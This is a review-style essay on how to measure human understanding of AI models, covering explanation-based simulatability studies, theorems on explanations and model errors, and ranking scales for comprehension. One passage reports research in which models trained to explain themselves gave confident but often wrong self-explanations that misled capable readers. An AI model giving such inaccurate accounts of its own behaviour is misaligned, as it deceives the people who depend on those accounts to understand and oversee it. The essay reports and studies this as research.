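Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's by replacing them with explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This may be right, but the other model's explanations still provided most of the benefit.

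Hong and Roth found something similar with questions about short passages of text. Step-by-step reasoning helped their predictor far more than justifications written after the answer. One model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers, though less. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 for the other two models. Much of what the predictor learned was therefore probably about the passage.

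It is unclear how far these results about language models apply to people. In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, a language model and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. The average gains were also much larger for language models, at about 15 or 30 percentage points depending on the predictor, compared with 2 for people. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the language models could decline to predict, which counted as an error, whereas people always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker predictor's overall accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent, mostly because it attempted more questions (91 per cent, up from 57). Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent.

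Language models can also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. A capable language model can work out the profession from the biography alone. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them. A predictor that always gave the true answer would therefore score 50 per cent. On several datasets, a predictor given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 70 per cent, so it must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions. Adding explanations changed little. The researchers suspect that predictors rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task, but accept that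 the explanations may have had some influence.

One remedy is to hide the names of the answers, so that the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only associates Class 0 with the word "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every genuine method they tested.

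The first of these problems is unlikely to have inflated the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. A predictor that can solve the task without the explanation has little room to improve with it, so the measured gain would, if anything, understate how much the explanation could help. The problem is more serious when someone infers from a small gain that an explanation is useless, because a human reader without the predictor's knowledge might have needed it.

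Whether an explanation helps or harms can depend on the reader's ability. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines strange things that language models do in ordinary use. In one case, a model described a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, its description gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

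Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such investigations and used them to train two models to explain their own behaviour. They then gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted whether particular changes to a prompt would change the behaviour. Before training, the explanations made no difference to the predictors' accuracy. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to give specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. The researchers think the strong predictors were capable enough for these details to mislead them.

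They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved the predictions of a strong model that already had the transcript. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one had caused the other.

These results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. It is much easier to explain how a model weighs ten facts about a patient than why it made a strange mistake in a long conversation. Nobody has repeated the comparison of weak and strong readers with human readers. If people show the same pattern, an explanation that helps a novice might mislead an expert who would have predicted better without it.

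### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

People often want to know when a model is wrong, which is a different question from what it will do. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person might understand. For the bank, the task decision boundary is who would repay, the model decision boundary is whom the model approves, and the model error is where the two differ.

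Two theorems cover explanations that developers derive from the model alone, such as SHAP and counterfactuals. If a person can't see the model's prediction, such an explanation can help them work it out. If they can see it, the explanation can't further improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they bring some intuitions about the task.

The explanation comes from the model, so it contains no information about the right answer that the model lacks. Chen and colleagues also assume that the prediction already uses all the information the model has. Someone with no knowledge of the task can therefore do no better than accept the prediction.

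One example is an alien who knows no human language and wants to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" in an article the model has classified as sport. The alien can learn that this string of symbols makes the model choose sport, which helps it predict the model's choices. But the alien can't tell whether the choice was right, because it doesn't know what "basketball" means.

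A person who knows the subject may also recognise that the model used something irrelevant, or used something relevant in the wrong way. For example, a doctor who sees that the pneumonia model assigned lower risks to patients with asthma will suspect a mistake, because asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. Someone with no medical knowledge could learn the same pattern and predict the model's output for every patient with asthma without suspecting anything.

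The theorems are idealised. If the bank shows that an applicant scored exactly 6, the lowest passing score, even a person who knows nothing about lending might reasonably think that a borderline approval is more likely to be a mistake than a clear one. With nothing else to go on, though, they would still do best to accept the approval. The theorems also don't cover explanations that include information from outside the model, such as how often the model has been right in similar cases, which Chen and colleagues recommend adding.

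In one experiment, 242 people used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Everyone saw a prediction from an artificial model, with a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. These participants agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, and the others 54 per cent. The 70 participants who had the intuitions the researchers expected considered education more important than age. They agreed with the same predictions 91 per cent of the time when education was highlighted and 84 per cent when age was.

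Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorems. It measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether they caught real mistakes. Half of the predictions also went against common intuitions by design, so people who could see the feature names were bound to disagree more. The last comparison still shows an effect of explanations, since only the highlight differed. It also shows a risk, because a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

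### What prediction misses

A person may predict a model well by memorising its decisions, while knowing nothing of its mechanism or training. Someone who knows how a model works may still be unable to predict it, because they cannot carry out the calculation or because the model does not behave the same way every time. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly on the same questions and found that its answers varied. Even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent.

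The choice of test cases can also hide a misunderstanding. Someone who believes the surrogate based on age will predict the model's decisions well for ordinary applicants, so the test's designer has to know enough about the model to include a case that exposes the mistake. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average score may give too little assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own test, a person who can run the model doesn't need to predict what it will do, because they can change the prompt and see what happens. They consider an open-ended explanation more useful, because it could reveal a cause that the reader had not thought of. With access to the bank's program, the newcomer could enter an income of 50,000 and see another refusal. They could also enter a longer time in the job, but they would only think to do so if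 they suspected that it mattered. A prediction test cannot measure whether an explanation would raise that suspicion, because the test already gives the reader the question.

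## Proposed levels of comprehension, from shallow to deep

A person may be able to predict a model's outputs, repeat the reason for a decision, get a different decision, notice a mistake, or say how the model works. Several researchers have sorted such abilities into levels. Their orders differ partly because the researchers rank different things, and some of the scales don't rank people.

The idea of levels is older than explainable AI, as Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) show in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals from the 1950s, now runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of their surroundings, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it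 means, and projecting what will happen next. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation" also has three, from bottom to top: association (knowing which things go together), intervention (knowing what would happen if one changed something), and counterfactuals (knowing what would have happened if things had been different).

### More of the explanation

In *What do you understand?*, Khalifa (2018) says that understanding comes in degrees, which he finds "painfully obvious" whenever he talks to his mechanic. Earlier philosophers who, like him, equated understanding with knowledge of an explanation treated it as all or nothing.

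The lowest degree is minimal understanding, which Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) defines as believing an explanation that is approximately correct. The established applicant reaches this level after reading that there was "one missed payment too many". The belief doesn't need good grounds at this level, so a lucky guess also counts.

From there, understanding can improve in two ways. The first is to learn more of what Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus, meaning all the correct explanations of an event and the relations between them. For the newcomer's refusal, the nexus includes the income, the missed payment, the short time in the job, and the fact that time in the job matters only because it doubles the penalty for a missed payment. A person grasps the nexus more completely if they know more of these items, more important ones, or more detail about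 them.

The second way is to hold the explanation more as a scientist would, by considering the plausible alternatives, comparing them using good evidence, and believing the one it best supports. Suppose two loan officers know the bank's entire rule. One read it in a manual, while the other also considered whether the bank penalises young people and ruled this out by testing the program. On Khalifa's account, the second officer understands the bank's refusals better.

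Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, complain that Khalifa does not really define scientific knowledge. This seems a little unfair, since Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, quotes a definition from Khalifa's book. By that definition, a person has scientific knowledge of an explanation if their belief in it is safe (it could not easily have been false) because they evaluated the alternatives in this way. But Hubert and Malfatti are right that it is unclear what "maximally" scientific knowledge would be. Khalifa needs this idea for the top of his spectrum, ideal understanding, which a person has only if it is logically impossible for anyone to understand the matter better.

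Most people who say they understand something are far from this ideal, and for Khalifa, how close they have to come depends on the context. He knows little more about why his car moves than that he presses the pedal, which counts as understanding on the road but not in a repair shop. Similarly, *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) describes a student whom people first credit with understanding and later do not, because they now expect more, even though the student has lost no understanding. The paper also notes that logicians have many formal tools for knowledge and belief, but far fewer for degrees of understanding or for comparing one person's understanding with another's.

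Khalifa's spectrum therefore has a lowest and a highest degree of understanding but no fixed levels in between. A bank could use it to judge that one loan officer understands a refusal better than another, but before testing its staff, the bank would have to decide how much understanding their work requires.

### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues wanted an account of understanding that researchers could test, so they describe it by what a person can do and group the relevant abilities into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager.

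| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising: knowing what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that the system has ranked April tenth | They seldom do, and instead choose participants who know the format or explain it to them first |
| Assessing: judging when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | April can judge whether a protected attribute, such as her sex, led to her rejection | People choose between classifiers that are equally accurate but work in different ways |
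| Predicting: anticipating what the system will do | A job consultant expects the system to rank April highly and tells her to apply | People work out what a model will output for a new case |
| Intervening: acting on the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows will raise her rank, or a developer makes the system fairer | People say which values would have to change to alter a classification, or they improve a classifier |
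| Explaining: giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts work together | Someone points to the features that influenced a ranking, or describes the whole system | People find the source of a classifier's failures |
| Designing: specifying the parts of a system and how they fit together | A developer plans a system that is both accurate and fair | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment, but developers can check whether a model they have built meets its requirements |

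They draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher abilities tend to be more demanding. But they accept that a person may have a higher ability without having the ones below it.

Intervening reverses the calculation used for predicting. To predict the newcomer's result at an income of 50,000, a person calculates forwards: 10 − 6 = 4, which is a refusal. To find the income the newcomer needs for approval, they start from the result they want and solve 2x − 6 ≥ 6, where x is the income in tens of thousands. This gives x ≥ 6, or at least 60,000. Anyone who can do the first calculation can probably do the second. With larger models, a person may be able to predict but not intervene, because they can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, but to intervene they usually need to know which variables to change.

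Intervening and explaining are at the same level. Both require some knowledge of the inputs or of what happens inside the system. Intervening also requires the technical skill to make changes, and explaining requires the ability to put that knowledge into words, so a person may be able to do one without the other.

Explaining is hard to confine to one level, however. Speith and colleagues count naming a few influential features as a partial explanation, while a complete one describes all the parts and how they interact. They concede that a complete explanation is essentially a design. Someone who writes down the whole loan rule has explained the program and given a programmer everything needed to rebuild it, which puts that person at the top of the pyramid. An engineer who trains a deep neural network has not designed it in this sense, because the engineer hasn't specified how it works.

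### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish "comprehension", which they use narrowly to mean knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", which means knowing how to do something. People can usually put what they comprehend into words, but some enabledness may be tacit. Both can be shallow or deep. Shallow comprehension consists of a few poorly connected ideas, and deep comprehension of many well-connected ones. People with shallow enabledness can follow a recipe, while those with deep enabledness can adapt what they do to new circumstances.

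Their main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". It sets a counter to 99 and then enters a while-loop, which repeats its instructions as long as a condition holds. In this case, as long as the counter is above 0, the loop prints a verse and lowers the counter by 1.

A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the instructions repeat while the counter is above 0. A person with deep comprehension also sees that the loop changes the counter its own condition depends on. They may notice that the program will print "1 bottles", or realise that a similar loop could keep trying to download a file until the whole file has arrived. With shallow enabledness, a person can make the song start at 77 or count down in twos. With deep enabledness, they can fix "1 bottles" by rearranging the lines and combining several loops.

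Crossing the two types with the two depths gives four fields:

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension | A novice can make a loop run exactly three times, but doesn't know that the condition could compare two variables, or how to write such conditions in general | An experienced, self-taught programmer gets the conditions right without any formal training in logic or algorithms |
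| Deep comprehension | A programmer fully grasps what makes the loop stop, but can't write it recursively, as a procedure that calls itself | A programmer easily finds and writes the right condition for a new task, using both theory and practical skill |

Buschmeier and colleagues associate the last field with agency, a person's ability to control and adapt their surroundings. They stress that the borders between the fields are fluid and that the depth of someone's understanding depends on the subject and the goal. Khalifa similarly holds that context sets the standard for understanding.

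The two types are also hard to separate in practice. Making the song count down in twos requires only shallow enabledness, because it takes a change of one digit. But the counter then passes through the odd numbers and reaches 1, which is still above 0, so the loop runs once more and the song ends with "-1 bottles of liquid on the wall". A person with deep comprehension would probably have predicted this.

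People move between the fields by what Buschmeier and colleagues call bootstrapping, a term from research on language learning. Progress in one ability supports progress in another. A novice who is used to handling code but knows little theory can change the program and learn what the condition does by watching what happens. Someone who knows the syntax but has little practice can work out the program's output on paper. If they rely on these methods alone, the first novice may form a wrong idea of how loops work, and the second may be unable to change the code without causing errors.

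The two types also don't always improve together. A person who can't program may learn to run a script using ready-made commands, and even to adapt it slightly, without comprehending any more than before. If someone then explains the script, the person's comprehension may catch up in steps. Comprehension can also decline as a skill becomes automatic. For example, people fluent in two languages switch between them without being aware of the rules they follow.

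Buschmeier and colleagues nevertheless hold that nobody reaches the deepest enabledness without deep comprehension. One of their own examples seems to count against this. Many native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read" but can't explain the choice, and Buschmeier and colleagues credit them with deep enabledness and shallow comprehension. Buschmeier and colleagues could reply that native speakers didn't learn this from an explanation, and that their account mainly concerns complex actions that people do learn from explanations. This claim is plausible but weaker than the original one, and they report no experiment of their own to support it.

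They also say that nobody can reach deep enabledness by rote, because memorised steps don't help in a new context. So the clerk who has memorised all 252 of the bank's decisions would not count as deeply enabled, even though nobody at the bank answers faster.

### Scales that rank explanations

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, propose a scorecard with seven levels, which they developed after discussions with developers in a US defence research programme on explainable AI. An explanation ranks higher the more it supports users who are trying to make sense of the system for themselves. The levels are:

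1. the features that the AI looked at
2. examples of cases it got right
3. examples of cases it got wrong
4. how it decides, for instance its rules
5. why it got certain cases wrong
6. contrasts that let the user explore what would change the output
7. an exchange in which the user's feedback improves the AI or its explanations, and the user's own picture of the AI improves too

Hoffman and colleagues used the scorecard to rate 34 explainable systems described in 33 articles, and found that many still offered only low-level explanations. Two raters initially agreed on only about half of the scores, then discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions over several rounds until they agreed on every score. This shows that people can learn to apply the scorecard consistently, but the raters were scoring descriptions of systems, and nobody tested whether users understood a system better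 if its explanations scored higher.

An explanation's score probably does not show how well its reader understands. An explanation gets the score of its highest-level part, and some systems reached level 6 because they included counterfactuals. By that standard, the sentence "An income of 45,000 would have been enough" is at level 6, while the bank's entire rule is at level 4. But an applicant who has mastered the rule can work out that sentence and thousands like it, and nobody could learn about the clause on recent starters from the sentence alone. Xuan, Small and colleagues also found that people often misjudge what a counterfactual states.

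In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) also rank explanations, but by which of the AI's processes each one covers. They call an explanation low-level and narrow if it covers only how the AI reached one decision from particular data. They want explanations that also cover the AI's beliefs and motivations, its guesses about what others intend, its reading of cultural expectations, and how it produced the explanation. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. A low-level explanation might be that the car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Explanations at other levels might be that it was trying to stay in the right lane because its exit was near, or that it believed the person was giving way.

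On this scale too, the level of an explanation can be very different from the level of a person's understanding. The loan rule has no motivations and doesn't predict anyone's intentions, so most of the higher levels don't apply to it, and a person could understand it completely from low-level explanations. A passenger might hear that the car "believed the person was giving way" and still not know when it would make the same mistake again.

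### Three levels for the loan rule

One reading of the proposals that rank people suggests a simpler scale with three levels. Researchers have not agreed on any such standard, and this scale suits a model as small as the loan rule better than it suits a neural network.

A person with shallow comprehension can state the reason given for one decision. One test question is "Why did the bank refuse the established applicant?" The answer "The applicant had missed one payment too many for someone on that income" passes, even if the person only read it in a letter. "The applicant hadn't been in the job for long enough" fails, because the applicant had been there for five years. This level is close to Khalifa's minimal understanding. It also requires recognising, since a person who mistook 5 for a good score could not make sense of the refusal.

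A person with medium comprehension can predict and change outcomes in new cases. The tester might ask: "An applicant earns 70,000, has missed two payments and started their job last year. Will the bank lend to them, and if not, what could they do about it?" A person passes by answering that the bank will refuse, because 14 − 12 = 2, but that the applicant could get the loan by raising their income to 90,000 (18 − 12 = 6) or by waiting until they have been in the job for two years, when 70,000 would be enough (14 − 6 = 8). Someone who answers "Yes, because 60,000 is enough for a person with two missed payments" fails. That figure is correct only for applicants with at least two years in the job, so this person has probably learned the surrogate without the job clause.

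Deep comprehension is being able to say how the parts of a model produce its behaviour, where it will fail, and how to rebuild it. The question could be: "How does the program reach its decisions, which of them would you distrust, and what would you do if the bank lost the program?" A passing answer might go as follows:

- The program doubles the income in tens of thousands, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, or 6 if the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, and approves anyone who scores at least 6.
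- It ignores existing debts, so it would approve a person with an income of 30,000 and a clean record however much they already owed. It also changes its mind too suddenly. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment scores 4 on the last day of their second year in the job and 7 the day after, though they can hardly have become so much more reliable overnight.
- To rebuild it, one could write the same rule again or fit a new one to the loan records. In the second case, one should check that the records contain enough recent starters with missed payments to justify a separate penalty.

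The clerk's answer would fail because it would not describe any part of the program or name an applicant who might be approved and then default. The clerk might say that one looks up the application in the table, that this goes wrong only if someone has miscopied an entry, and that the bank could replace the program by copying out the table again. The new copy would indeed make the right decision for all 252 applications.

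A person could pass one part of the deep question and fail another. Someone who knows the formula but nothing about lending could rebuild the program perfectly without knowing which of its decisions to distrust. Speith and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where someone who doesn't know the field may be able to explain an output but not judge whether it was appropriate.

The scale also changes subject as it gets deeper. The shallow question is about one decision, the medium one is about the program's overall behaviour, and the deep one is mostly about its mechanism and training. One could instead ask harder questions about a single decision, such as whether the newcomer would have got the loan after two years in the job. (The answer is no, because 8 − 3 = 5.) A person who answers this correctly and can explain why understands that refusal fairly deeply, whatever else they know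 about the program.

### Disagreement about the middle

The proposals differ most over what belongs at the medium level, and prediction is the clearest example. Endsley puts projection at the highest of her three levels, while Speith and colleagues put predicting halfway up their pyramid. They also say predicting corresponds closely to association, which Pearl and Mackenzie put at the bottom of their ladder.

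These placings probably reflect different interests. Someone who has to react to their surroundings may only need to know what will happen next. Pearl and Mackenzie are concerned with causes, and a person can often predict well without knowing any. Someone who wrongly believes that the bank penalises the young would predict nearly all of its decisions correctly, but could not tell a refused applicant what to change.

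For this reason, the medium question above asks for both a prediction and a way to change the outcome. Speith and colleagues would place knowing how to change the outcome one level above predicting it. The difference is small for the loan rule, but for a model with hundreds of inputs it may be better to split the medium level in two.

They would also object to the border between medium and deep, because they put explaining at the same level as intervening and the three-level scale does not. Their distinction between partial and complete explanations could resolve this. Someone who gives a partial explanation by naming the features that mattered in a decision may still be at the shallow level, especially if they are repeating what a letter told them. A complete explanation of how the parts interact belongs at the deep level.

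Judging mistakes is similarly difficult to place. Speith and colleagues put assessing just above recognising, although they relate it to evaluating, the fifth of the six levels in the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy. Both positions are reasonable because the tasks vary so much in difficulty. Anyone can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a person as a gorilla. Predicting which loans a bank will regret is much harder, and answering the deep question requires that kind of judgment.

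Buschmeier and colleagues describe a transition between shallow and deep comprehension, but no medium level. People reach this transition when they can apply what they know without being prompted. This is a stricter standard than the medium question, which states exactly what to work out and includes all the numbers needed. To meet it, an applicant would have to think of the clause about recent starters unprompted, for example when a better-paid job comes up a month before they plan to apply for a loan.

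## Whether levels of comprehension form a single order

People's understanding of a model may not fit on a single scale from shallow to deep. On such a scale, of any two people, either one understands the model better or both understand it equally well. This would be convenient for a bank that wants to test its staff, but one loan officer may be better at predicting a lending model's decisions, and another at explaining how the model reaches them.

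A ranking is a total order if it places every item above or below every other, as height does for people if we ignore ties. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose one person outranks another as a linguist exactly when they speak all the other's languages and at least one more. Someone who speaks French and German then outranks someone who speaks only French. But if one person speaks French and German and another speaks French and Spanish, neither outranks the other, so the two are incomparable.

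Incomparable people are not tied, because a small improvement by one of them would break a tie. If two people are exactly the same height and one grows by a millimetre, that person is now taller. But if the German speaker also learns Italian, the two linguists are still incomparable, because only the other linguist speaks Spanish.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

A similar rule works for understanding. One person understands a model better than another if they can do everything the other can do, and more. Speith and colleagues hold something close to this, that a person who has an ability to a higher degree than someone else also understands to a higher degree, other things being equal. This leaves open what to conclude when other things are not equal.

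Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a model that has 40 inputs, then tests how well three employees can predict its decisions on new applicants and explain how it works. Scores run from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| | Predicting | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ana has dealt with applicants for years and has a good sense of whom the model approves. Ben helped to build it and can describe its parts, but he can't do the arithmetic in his head. Cara has done both jobs. She predicts as well as Ana and explains as well as Ben, so she understands the model better than either of them. Ana and Ben are incomparable, because Ana predicts better and Ben explains better.

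The bank could force a ranking by taking a weighted average. If prediction counts for 0.7 and explanation for 0.3, Ana comes out ahead:

Ana: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
Ben: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59

If prediction has a weight of 0.3 and explanation 0.7, Ben scores higher, 0.71 to 0.41. They tie at 0.62 if prediction has a weight of 0.6. So the bank's choice of weights determines which of them understands the model better. Cara comes first as long as both weights are above zero.

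The difficulty of the tests matters too. Suppose the bank makes the explanation test easier, so that Ana scores 0.6 and Ben and Cara both score 0.9. With equal weights, Ben was ahead of Ana by 0.65 to 0.55 on the original tests, but now Ana is ahead by 0.75 to 0.70, even though everyone's rank on each test is the same. The simple rule avoids this problem because it depends only on who did better on each test.

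The simple rule often gives no answer. If people's results on different tests were unrelated and nobody ever tied, two people chosen at random would be comparable half the time with two tests. With six tests, one for each of the abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, the same person would have to do better on all six, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Real abilities are probably positively correlated, which makes comparable pairs more common. If the correlation is strong enough, a single scale is a reasonable approximation.

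### Abilities that come apart

Abilities form a ladder only if anyone who has a higher ability also has all the lower ones. It isn't enough for the higher ones to be harder. Speith and colleagues' pyramid is not a ladder in this sense. For example, a programmer might trace exactly how the hiring system ranked an applicant without knowing whether the applicant suited the job.

This shows that the programmer has skipped a level. For someone to be incomparable with the programmer, that person must be able to assess but not explain. Speith and colleagues allow for such people too, since they say that a person can notice a system's bad outputs without being able to predict what it will do. An experienced recruiter might spot an absurd ranking while knowing nothing about how the system works. The recruiter and the programmer are then incomparable, although the programmer has the ability that is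 higher in the pyramid.

Buschmeier and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases. Native English speakers have deep enabledness and shallow comprehension, while some learners of English have the opposite, knowing what the present progressive means and how to form it but not being able to produce it spontaneously in conversation. They also describe a person who knows all about spinning wheels and the properties of fibres but doesn't know how fast to draw out the fibre or how to stop the wheel.

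Psychologists call knowledge "inert" when people have it but fail to use it. Buschmeier and colleagues list several possible causes, including a lack of practice, a lack of motivation, and a failure to recognise that the knowledge applies to the situation. This makes a poor result on a practical test hard to interpret. A loan officer who gives the wrong figure to someone who recently started a job may not know the clause about time in the job, or may know it well but not have thought of it.

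Buschmeier and colleagues also think that extreme cases are rare, because comprehension and enabledness usually support each other. If they are right, a single scale would rank most people well enough to be useful. But two people can be incomparable even if neither is an extreme case. If Ana scored 0.71 on predicting and 0.69 on explaining, and Ben scored 0.69 and 0.71, neither would rank above the other, although such small differences would matter little to the bank.

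The ranking can also change with the help people may use during a test. Buschmeier and colleagues count the flexible use of outside resources, such as a colleague, a web search or a chatbot, as part of enabledness. If the bank let its employees run the model during the prediction test, they would all score 1, and Ben would rank above Ana because he explains better. If it instead let them consult the model's documentation during the explanation test, Ana might do as well as Ben, and would then rank above him because she predicts better. Speith and colleagues would object that reading out an explanation is not explaining. They suggest asking people to put the explanation in their own words, or to make predictions about a range of changed cases.

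The word "level" doesn't always imply a ranking of people. Sokol and Flach describe the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of understanding a device that processes information: the problem it solves, the representations and procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries them out. Marr considered the levels only loosely related, and thought that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. For instance, explaining why birds fly requires aerodynamics, not just the study of feathers. A bank manager may know what the loan program is for, and a technician may know how the computer runs it, but neither necessarily understands it better.

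### Soundness and completeness

Even on a single task, such as predicting, it can be unclear who does better. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to describe explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Sokol and Flach apply the same distinction to a person's understanding, which may be accurate about particular cases, general, or both.

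In the hypothetical group of 100 applicants under the original loan rule, 12 are recent starters with a missed payment. One loan officer has learned the surrogate that omits the job clause, along with a warning that it doesn't hold for these 12. This officer makes no prediction about them and gets the other 88 decisions right. Another officer has learned the same surrogate without the warning, applies it to everyone, and gets 92 right and 8 wrong. The first officer's understanding is sounder but covers fewer cases.

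If the bank counts only right answers, the officer without the warning wins by 92 to 88. If it also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the officer with the warning wins by 88 to 84. The two would tie if it subtracted half a point instead. The penalty should probably be larger than half a point for an officer who advises applicants, since an applicant who hears "I don't know" can ask someone else.

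Kulesza and colleagues tested how well 17 people, none with a background in computer science, understood a program that recommends music. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, and then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Participants heard up to eight recommended songs, received written explanations, and said why they thought the program had picked each song. Their score was the number of correct statements they made in these answers and in a questionnaire, minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. A person who made ten correct and four incorrect statements would therefore get the same score as someone who made six correct statements and no incorrect ones.

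The most sound explanations described the program's actual trees. Less sound ones described a single tree that imitated them, or a tree that used only one property of a song, such as its loudness. The more complete explanations included more kinds of information, such as an overview of the whole process, and showed more of the similar listeners. There were four versions:

| Soundness | Completeness | How participants did |
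|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| Low | High | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst |

The version that is high on both soundness and completeness ranks above the other three, which cannot be ranked against one another. The medium version is not between the other two, because it is less sound than one and less complete than the other. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best, as a compromise between information and simplicity. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. This may be right, but each version had only four or five participants, so the order of the lower three is very uncertain.

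Participants rated how accurate the explanations were and how much of the important information they included, and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. So the bank probably can't tell from an explainee's impression whether an explanation is incomplete or wrong.

### A logic for "understands better"

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* develops a formal logic for comparing how well people understand why something is so. It gives every explanation a whole-number grade. A person meets standard *n* of understanding for a statement if they know that the statement is true and have an explanation of it with a grade of at least *n*. The explanation must be the same in every situation that they can't rule out.

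This last condition covers people who are unsure of the cause. Someone who thinks that either lightning or arson started a forest fire can't rely on either explanation alone. They have the explanation "lightning or arson", but the logic grades such a combination lower than either of its parts because it doesn't identify the actual cause. If both parts have grade 1, the combination has grade 0 and meets no standard.

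An explanation of grade 3 also has a grade of at least 2, so anyone who meets a standard meets all the lower ones. The standards number the levels on Khalifa's spectrum: standard 1 is minimal understanding, standard 2 is everyday understanding, and some higher standard is what a typical scientist has. Ideal understanding means meeting every standard.

A person's degree of understanding is the highest standard they meet, or 0 if they meet none. If *i* and *j* are people and φ is a statement, then

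*i* understands why φ better than *j* if degree(*i*, φ) > degree(*j*, φ) and *j* knows that φ.

The paper's example is understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. If a child understands this to degree 1, a student to degree 2 and a researcher to degree 3, the researcher understands it better than the student, who understands it better than the child. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun but not why has degree 0, so the child understands it better. Someone who doesn't know that the Earth orbits the Sun falls outside the comparison, because nobody counts as understanding it better than they do.

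The comparison is always about one statement. Suppose the bank sets three standards for understanding a refusal:

1. naming something that counted against the applicant
2. also giving the income that would have been enough
3. also working out the score from the rule

The established applicant and the newcomer each have a letter with the income figure for their own case. Each has also heard that a missed payment counted against the other. Their degrees are then:

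| | Established applicant's refusal | Newcomer's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Established applicant | 2 | 1 |
| Newcomer | 1 | 2 |

The established applicant understands one refusal better, and the newcomer the other. This is consistent, but the logic doesn't determine who understands the bank's refusals better overall. One could add a rule that a person is ahead overall if they are ahead on at least one statement and behind on none. The two applicants would then be incomparable, like Ana and Ben.

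Two people who know the same statement are always either tied or ranked, because their degrees are numbers. This doesn't solve the problem of Ana and Ben, because someone has to grade their explanations first. The paper explicitly leaves open what makes one standard higher than another. It might be how specific an explanation is, how well it fits into a larger body of knowledge, or how well it holds up when circumstances change. If Ben's explanation is more specific and Ana's holds up in more cases, whoever assigns the grades has to decide which matters more, just as the bank did when it chose the weights.

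The paper also proves a result that shows why the standards must be nested, with each one including those below it. If there is a highest standard, *i* understands why φ better than *j* exactly when *j* knows that φ and *i* meets at least one standard that *j* doesn't. Suppose the bank used this test with two separate standards, such as a score of at least 0.8 on predicting and at least 0.7 on explaining. If Ana met only the prediction standard and Ben met only the explanation standard, each would understand the model better than the other, which the logic rules out.

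### Two measures that give a number

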